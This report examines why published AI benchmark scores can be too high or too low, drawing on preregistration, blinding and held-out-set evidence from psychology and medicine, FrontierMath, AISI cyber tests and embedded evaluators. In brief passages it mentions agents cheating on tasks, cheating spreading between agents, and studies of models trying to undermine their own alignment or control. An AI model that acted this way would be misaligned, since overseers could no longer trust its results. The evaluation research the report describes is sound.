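A score published at launch can underestimate what the model can do. Two harness changes by OpenAI, for example, almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. If a later technique brings out more of a dangerous capability, the developer may turn out to have released the model with too few safeguards. Testers also have little time before a launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its release.

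### When developers and outsiders tested the same capability

GPT-5 is the clearest case of an outsider reporting a higher capability than the developer did. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI described its hacking ability as similar to that of earlier models. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report that the model doubled the performance of their company's hacking agent. They also say GPT-5 performed as expected on its own, so the difference came from combining it with XBOW's harness.

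XBOW sells this agent, so it benefits from a striking result. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5 with OpenAI, found the model smarter than earlier ones but not dependable enough as a tool for attacks. Both findings can be true, because an agent can double its performance and still be unreliable.

In 2026, outside tests mostly supported the developers' more alarming assessments. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was overhyped. It put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 2 to 3 months ahead. AISI said in December that its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra supported OpenAI's view that both models were at the Critical level. OpenAI had given them that rating even though it brings restrictions, so developers don't always act on the incentive to report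 a low score. A reputation for dangerous ability may also attract customers and investors.

Outside evaluators' results depended heavily on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate on hard challenges involving real systems was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model could exploit previously unknown flaws in mobile operating systems and databases, so someone who saw only its failure on AISI's test would badly underestimate its abilities.

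### An outside test that was too easy

AISI's test of the Astra models also contained an error in the opposite direction. The models had to take administrative control of the research systems in a fictional company's network, starting from a machine outside the protected systems with no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

AISI meant the models to start by breaking into the network's outer machines. But a mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected services directly (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI compares this to an attack in which the intruder already has a foothold.

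For the attack that AISI intended to test, the chance of success is

chance of getting past the outer machines × chance of taking control from there.

The test mainly measured the second part. If a model could get past the outer machines only half the time, its success rate on the intended test would be about 50% instead of 100%. Nobody knows the real figure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

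The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected, because that model presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The test was also easier than a real attack because no security staff were watching, some of the Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked recent updates. But the models had no internet access, and AISI says that a better harness, a larger budget or human help could have improved their results.

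AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for what the models can do from a foothold in this network, but not for an attack from outside, where they might have succeeded less often. AISI was independent, with no product to sell, but still made the mistake, which it disclosed itself.

### Which way a score is likely to err

The likely direction of the error depends on what the developer gains from a high score and what the reader wants to know.

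| What the reader wants to know | The developer benefits from a high score | A high score brings restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary users will get | Probably too high | Could be either |
| The most that anyone could get from the model | Could be either | Probably too low |

An advertised programming score probably overstates how well the model will perform for customers with ordinary tools, because the developer had a reason to find the settings that suit its model. The same score may understate the most the model can do, since someone may soon build a better harness. A weak result on a hacking test probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve with the model. If the developer ran the test without safeguards, the result may still overstate what ordinary users could achieve.

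The incentive depends on whose score it is as well as on the type of test. Rivals' scores in a developer's table are more likely to be too low, especially if the developer ran those tests itself. Some incentives are mixed, such as when a dangerous-capability result brings both restrictions and publicity. In those cases, and in the two cells marked "could be either", readers shouldn't adjust the score up or down without evidence about how the developer ran the test.

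## Preregistration in psychology and in AI evaluations

A developer that writes down its plan before a test has less room to make favourable choices afterwards. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they see any results, usually as a dated document in a public registry, so that anyone can compare the plan with the published study. Medicine's best-known registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Psychologists adopted preregistration later, after learning that many of their published findings could not be replicated.

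### The replication crisis

Researchers call this discovery the replication crisis. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) is the main measurement of it. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Each team chose one key result before collecting any data, sent its protocol to the original authors for review and registered the protocol publicly.

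Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant result. When the teams repeated those 97, only 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction. The average effect, measured as a correlation coefficient (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), fell by about half, from 0.40 to 0.20.

The replications had, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the original size (their statistical power). If every original effect had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 replications would have succeeded.

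A replication can fail even when the original finding was true, because the effect may be smaller than first reported or may depend on conditions that the new team didn't recreate. Replications succeeded for 14 of 55 results in social psychology (25%) and 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology (50%). The teams mostly avoided studies that needed rare participants or special equipment, so the overall success rate of 36% is only a rough estimate for psychology as a whole.

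The winner's curse can explain much of the drop in effect sizes. Journals prefer significant results, and in a small study an estimated effect must be large to be significant, so the published estimates tend to be ones that came out too high by chance. Flexible analysis (the forking paths described earlier) raises them further.

Nothing suggests that AI scores are inflated by half. Epoch AI's re-runs on GPQA Diamond came within 3 points of the published scores. But those re-runs used the same questions, whereas the psychology replications recruited new participants. Testing models on new questions is a closer equivalent, and some models' scores have dropped by far more than 3 points on such tests.

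### What changed when researchers fixed their plans first

The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews their plan and agrees to publish the study. The researchers then have less reason to search for a positive result, and the journal can't reject the paper for lacking one.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. O'Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that the comparison is weakened because the ordinary papers were a random sample and could differ from the registered reports in topic, journal and method.

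O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period and, as far as possible, with the same topic and design. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report received at least partial support, compared with 78% in an ordinary paper. The gap is smaller than in the earlier comparison but still large.

Matching can't remove every difference. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, which would lower the success rate even if they analysed the data just as honestly. Poor quality is a less likely explanation for the lower rate. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 reviewers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour, and the ordinary papers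 did not score higher on any of 19 criteria.

The evidence from medicine is more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
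|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

A trial's primary outcome is the result researchers name as the main test of the treatment, such as deaths from heart disease. Before registration, they could measure many outcomes and emphasise the one that looked best. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a benefit, which is close to the earlier rate of 57%.

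This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. All the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with stronger alternatives, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo.

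Another doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened, by the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, so they must have registered partway through. Late registration can still prevent researchers from switching outcomes, provided they haven't seen the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the trial begins.

Ordinary preregistration, in which nobody reviews the plan and no journal promises to publish, has a weaker record than registered reports. In 193 matched pairs of psychology studies, the preregistered studies found support for 69% of their hypotheses on average and the others for 68%, though the preregistered studies had larger samples. Part of the advantage of registered reports may therefore come from the review and the promise to publish, which an AI developer would not get by merely uploading a plan.

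### Plans that researchers don't follow

A plan also has little effect if researchers depart from it without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

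Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each contained at least one change that the researchers hadn't fully disclosed. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it checked had followed their plans or disclosed every change.

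These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Claesen and colleagues counted a study even if its only undisclosed change was small, and they didn't measure whether the changes affected the results. Some changes are also improvements. One research team had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so in the paper, as researchers should when they deviate from their plan.

Medical researchers have similar trouble despite a longer history of registration. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

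Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. Checking each trial had taken one to seven hours. A registry of AI evaluations would need people to do these checks and somewhere to publish what they find.

Even advocates of preregistration have wrongly described their analyses as preregistered. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new psychology findings replicated at a high rate when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Among other problems, they had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although they had said they did. Readers should therefore give little weight to a claim of preregistration unless somebody has compared the paper with the plan.

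### Preregistration for AI models

Researchers had proposed preregistration for machine learning before AI agents became common. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a two-part form for studies that train predictive models. Researchers complete the first part before training, stating what they want to predict, how they will divide the data, which measure of success they will use and which other methods they will compare with their own. They complete the second part after training but before the final test, giving the finished model's settings and any changes to the first part.

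This division suits AI development. Engineers need freedom while they build a model, because a plan that fixed everything at the start would be out of date within weeks. They need much less once they begin the test they intend to publish.

Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be reminded to commit to a choice, and some would probably have tried two ways of framing the problem and kept the better one. Just after the students completed the form, the researchers asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three described changing the model and reusing the test data, which would make the new score too high and which the form was meant to prevent. With six students and no comparison group, the trial is weak evidence of how well the form works, but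 it suggests that some researchers need training as well as a form.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a longer preregistration form for experiments that study how AI models behave. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the token limits, the rules for retries and refusals, and the version of any AI judge. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

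To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions.

On Vaccaro's scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could pick a few versions and report strong anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. The full range overstates researchers' freedom in a typical study, because it includes real differences between models and questions, and few researchers would publish a result from a single question.

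Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their questions and measure are already fixed. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, but less convincing for tests of agents, where changing the harness alone has moved scores by 10 points or more. A developer that runs an agent benchmark can still make many of the choices on Vaccaro's list.

Few AI researchers preregister their work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI conferences and journals don't require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. The workshops used the registered-report model, which needs qualified reviewers for every plan, whereas a simple dated plan only has to be stored by somebody.

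Some researchers have preregistered experiments on AI models. Vaid preregistered 17 on how cheating spreads between agents and found large effects. But Vaid was testing the causes of a behaviour and was not selling a model. Developers seem to preregister their capability evaluations very rarely, so there is no direct evidence of how much preregistration would lower their scores.

### When the measure is poor

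Preregistration also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can register a measure that has little to do with success in real use. In their example, from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post, a model can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten shares, because very few posts do. The same model and data explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A researcher could register the first measure, follow the plan exactly and still give a misleading impression of how predictable sharing is.

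In AI evaluations, as in psychology, preregistration does not correct a flawed measure. If OpenAI had preregistered its 2024 test of o3 on FrontierMath, readers would have known the computing budget and the problem set in advance, but the answer key would still have contained the errors that Epoch AI later corrected. A preregistered score on SWE-bench Verified would also count fixes that the projects' maintainers would reject.

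Publishing the plan can still help if critics read it in time. They could object to a weak measure before anyone knows which model it favours, when the developer has less reason to defend it. This is one advantage of registered reports over a private, dated file.

### Rehearsing before registering

AI evaluations are hard to preregister mainly because a developer can run the test first. The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied each cost more than $500,000 a year and usually lasted several years, so nobody could run one in secret to see how it would end. A benchmark is far cheaper to run. AISI paid about $10 for each large-budget attempt at a hacking task, and at that price a developer could attempt all 500 tasks in a benchmark for $5,000, look at the score and then register the plan that produced it.

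Vaccaro quotes economists including Horton, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Researchers who review existing medical studies are also tempted to try many analyses, since reanalysing the literature costs almost nothing, and they now have their own widely used registry.

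Vaccaro is right that researchers need more restraint when experiments are cheap. But a registration limits only the choices made after its date, so it does little if the researcher has already seen the results. Vaccaro tries to address this with a form on which researchers give the history of earlier tests and state that data collection hasn't begun. A dishonest developer could lie about both, though that would be riskier than staying silent.

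Even when a developer registers after a rehearsal, requiring it to run the test again removes some of the luck from its score. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions of a model on the same 500 tasks, and the best one scores 1.5 points too high by luck, as in the earlier example with correlated errors. Some of that luck comes from the particular run, and the rest comes from the version happening to suit those 500 tasks. If each source accounts for half of the variance, a fresh run will remove about 0.75 points of the excess on average, and the other 0.75 points will remain because the tasks haven't changed.

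A fresh run also won't remove the gains from tuning a harness to the benchmark. The engineers in the earlier example could register their tuned harness, run it again and expect the same 69%.

One answer is to log every run. A student in Hofman and colleagues' trial suggested automatically recording and dating each step of the work. For an AI benchmark, the log would list the date, model version, harness and score of every run, including those the developer stopped early. Readers would then have the figures they need to correct the best score for the winner's curse.

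The log is easier to trust when an outside organisation holds the answers and grades every submission, because it can count the submissions itself. If the benchmark is public, the developer can run it on its own machines and leave the run out of the log. An outsider would need the developer's computing records to detect this, and even then it might be hard to tell a benchmark run from ordinary development work.

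A stronger safeguard is to release the questions only after the developer has registered its plan. The developer can practise on old questions as much as it likes, but it can't choose a model version or harness by its score on questions it hasn't seen. This also removes the need to trust a log. The approach requires a supply of new questions and somebody to keep them secret until the plan is registered.

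### A sample registration

The following registration is for an imaginary programming benchmark with 300 tasks. A developer that has already chosen its settings could fill out the registration in an afternoon.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 November, with the safeguards that customers will get, at high reasoning effort |
| Task list | All 300 tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark |
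| Harness version | Version 1.4, with a command line and a file editor, no internet access, and the full prompt attached |
| Attempts | Four independent attempts at each task, with no choosing between them |
| Budget | 2 million tokens and three hours for each attempt |
| Grading rule | The benchmark's own tests. Two reviewers read the transcript of every pass, and an attempt that they agree was a cheat counts as a failure |
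| Exclusions | None. If the equipment fails, the developer may restart the attempt twice, after which it counts as a failure |
| Main measure | Pass@1, averaged over the four attempts, with a standard error that treats the tasks as the sample |
| Earlier runs | 14 runs on this benchmark since 1 September, using six snapshots and three prompts, with all scores attached |
| Publication | The developer will publish the main measure by 15 December, whatever the result, and list every change to this plan |

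A preregistration entry for reasoning effort would have settled in advance which setting OpenAI should use for GPT-6 Astra's headline score on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that wants to report several settings can register all of them and publish every result. Vaccaro recommends this, along with a rule for combining the results, for researchers who want to show that a finding holds across models or prompts.

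The entry for earlier runs is the easiest to falsify but also one of the most useful. A reader who sees 14 earlier runs will treat the final score with more caution than if there had been none. Without the promise to publish, a developer could register ten evaluations and report only the three that went well.

Suppose the developer carries out the plan and the model succeeds in 780 of its 1,200 attempts, with no cheating. Another 30 attempts failed because of equipment faults, even after two restarts. Under the registered rules, the score is

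780 / 1,200 = 65.0%.

Leaving out the 30 faulty attempts would raise the score to 780 / 1,170, or 66.7%. If the model solved 234 of the 300 tasks at least once, the developer could also report a pass@4 of 78%. All three figures are accurate, and the developer may publish them all. But 65.0% belongs in the headline, because the developer chose that measure before it knew which one would give the highest figure.

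The plan may contain a mistake, such as the five-token limit that made all of GPT-5.4's requests fail on SecEval. A developer that had registered such a limit should publish the scores with and without it, explain the error and attach the failed requests. Readers could then confirm that the change was justified and use the higher score.

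## Held-out tests and blinded outside judges

A registered plan fixes the settings of a test in advance, but the developer may still know the questions and judge the answers. An outside organisation can keep some of the questions secret as a held-out set, or grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, which researchers call blinding. The best evidence on blinding comes from medicine.

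### Assessors who know who got the treatment

In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judge the same outcome, but only one set knows which patients received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

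They measured each treatment's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A lower ratio favors the treatment. The unblinded assessors' odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing who got the treatment made it look better.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the others. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.43, the ratio the assessors would have found if they had counted 30 failures among the treated patients, a change of verdict on only 10 of the 200 patients. In the real trials, changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients was enough to remove the difference.

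A similar shift could matter a lot in an AI comparison. Suppose judges grade 500 answers from each of two models, and knowing the names changes 3% of the 1,000 grades. If all 30 changes raise the grades of the developer's own model, its score rises by 6 points. This is only an illustration, because many benchmarks leave the grader nothing to decide. Blinding matters most when a person or an AI model grades long answers, or decides whether an attempt involved cheating or whether a crashed run should count.

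A larger study, which Hróbjartsson also worked on, found no effect. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials that had blinded assessors with similar trials that didn't. Across 46 groups of trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio of estimated treatment effects between the two kinds of trial averaged 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference.

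Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones can hide a bias, because the trials also differ in many other ways. Having a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients removes most of those differences, but few trials do this and they may not be typical. The review *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from within trials as moderately certain and the evidence from comparing trials as less certain. Unblinded judges therefore probably favour the new treatment when the outcome is subjective, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

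AI evaluators could measure the effect directly by having judges grade the same answers with and without the models' names. METR did not tell its maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix, but it had no unblinded group for comparison. To blind judges, an evaluator can remove the names, put all the answers in one format and shuffle them together with answers from rival models. Some judges will still recognise a model's style, so the evaluator can afterwards ask the judges to guess which model wrote each answer. If they do no better than chance, the blinding worked.

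### Sponsored trials

A well-blinded trial can still favour its sponsor. For Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

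Sponsored studies also had satisfactory blinding more often than the others, and Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the studies assigned patients to groups or followed them up. The researchers concluded that the usual quality checks can't explain the bias. For example, a sponsor could run a trial impeccably but compare its drug with a weak alternative. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, in which case part of the difference in results would be real.

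An AI developer has similar options. It can pick a benchmark that suits its model or copy a rival's score from a weaker harness, and a reviewer who checks only how the developer ran its own test will find nothing wrong. But readers can't turn the figure of 1.27 into a discount, because it describes how often results are favourable rather than the size of the effect. Lundh and colleagues found the reviewed papers on effect sizes too inconsistent to combine.

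Publishing more documents may not help much either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The rate was 90% among trials with a publicly available full protocol and 84% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Trials with favourable results may attract more citations, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary trials.

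### How a held-out set wears out

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen or tune a harness to them. But each score it receives on a held-out set reveals a little about the answers, which the developer can use to choose its next submission.

As an extreme example, suppose a held-out set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 400 sheets of random answers. About half will score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and answers each question with their majority vote. The kept sheets are each right about 51.3% of the time on these questions, and the vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined sheet will score about 64%. The same method would get 50% on new questions.

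Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe this attack in *The Ladder* (2015). Honest developers don't behave this way, and the Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting even after thousands of submissions. Held-out sets therefore seem to become unreliable much more slowly in practice than they could in theory.

For AI models, exposure is probably the greater danger. To test a closed model, an outside evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to store the questions or train on them, but the evaluator can't easily verify that the developer keeps the promise.

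### Two ways to make a held-out set last longer

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed one method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). It requires a second set of questions that the developer can see. For each submission, the organiser follows these steps:

1. Score the submission on both the visible set and the held-out set.
2. If the two scores are close, return only the visible score, which the developer could have calculated itself.
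3. If they are far apart, return the held-out score with some random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, retire the held-out set.

The organiser also adds noise to the cutoff for "close". A developer that hasn't overfitted learns almost nothing about the held-out answers, so it can keep testing. Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment on data in which none of the 10,000 variables was connected to the outcome. An analyst who chose variables by checking an ordinary held-out set appeared to predict the outcome with 63% accuracy. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near the true 50%.

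Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards. The organiser sets a minimum step, such as 1 percentage point, and then does the following:

1. Score the new submission on the held-out set.
2. Compare the score with the same team's best published score.
3. If it is better by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Under these rules, the contestant with 400 random sheets would get the same reply almost every time and so couldn't tell which sheets to keep. But the best single sheet would still score about 55% by luck, and the organiser would eventually publish roughly that score. The Ladder limits what a team can learn from repeated submissions but doesn't remove the winner's curse.

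Both methods work best with thousands of questions, because on a small set the noise or the step must be so large that it hides real progress. They also depend on the questions staying secret. An organiser with a few hundred expensive questions will usually do better by limiting the number of submissions and replacing the questions regularly.

### FrontierMath's held-out problems

FrontierMath shows what a small held-out set can and cannot establish. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

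Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares a model's results on the two kinds of problem. Tiers 1–3 contain the easier problems and Tier 4 the hardest. The numbers of solved problems below are calculated from the published percentages.

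| Problems | Number | What OpenAI has | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, not held out | 237 | Problems and solutions | 123 (52%) |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Problems only | 22 (42%) |
| Tier 4, not held out | 28 | Problems and solutions | 7 (25%) |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 11 (55%) |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch says that this difference isn't statistically significant. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

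√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) = 0.076,

or 7.6 points. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 15 points here. Nobody can tell a smaller gap from chance with this many problems.

The result is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's access made no difference. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 25 points in favour of the problems with known solutions to about 4 points against them. If the true gap were 10 points, a comparison of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Even with half of the 290 problems held out, a gap would still have needed to be about 11.5 points to reach significance. Epoch would need about 770 problems in each group for a 5-point gap to reach significance.

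In Tier 4, the gap was 30 points in the opposite direction. A simple test of two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would count as significant. Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways the 18 solved problems could fall into the two groups, gives about 0.07. The exact test is more reliable with so few problems, and its result is consistent with Epoch's verdict.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain why a model would do better on the ones OpenAI doesn't have. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 held-out ones. The held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 could equally be harder than the others.

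A control model would help separate difficulty from access. OpenAI has exclusive access, so Epoch could use a Claude or Gemini model of similar ability as the control. Access doesn't guarantee first place. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led the rankings when the corrected version of FrontierMath came out in June.

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores come from the version before those corrections. The old mistakes could now serve as a test for memorised answers. If a model repeatedly gave the old key's wrong answers on problems whose solutions OpenAI has, that would be strong evidence of contamination.

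The corrections also show that mistakes are harder to find in a private benchmark, which only a few people can check, than in a public one. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, but it eventually found errors in 42%.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside tester with access only to the finished model can't see how many versions or settings the developer tried. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

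Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

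OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations for the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but considers the four organisations credible.

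The table compares three of these projects.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture bad behaviour |

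None of these projects checks the capability scores in a launch announcement. Transluce comes closest. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own evaluations, but those evaluations measure behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model misses problems that arise earlier in development. Testing only the final model also misses selection effects. An evaluator with access to the computing records could count the runs behind a published score.

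METR's first large report from this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors.

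METR secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgement of it.

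Access did let METR check Anthropic's public report against a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers could not have noticed the difference from the public report alone.

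Outside evaluators also make analytical choices that affect their results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used benchmark scores to calculate a rate of improvement for Anthropic's models that was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Independence removes the incentive to pick the most flattering figure, but it doesn't narrow the range.

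### Cost and dependence

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to answer one main question about one company. Re-running a benchmark takes much less work, but no evaluator could audit every score in every announcement this closely. An evaluator could instead audit a few scores, chosen at random after publication. If developers don't know which scores will be chosen, they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

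The evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

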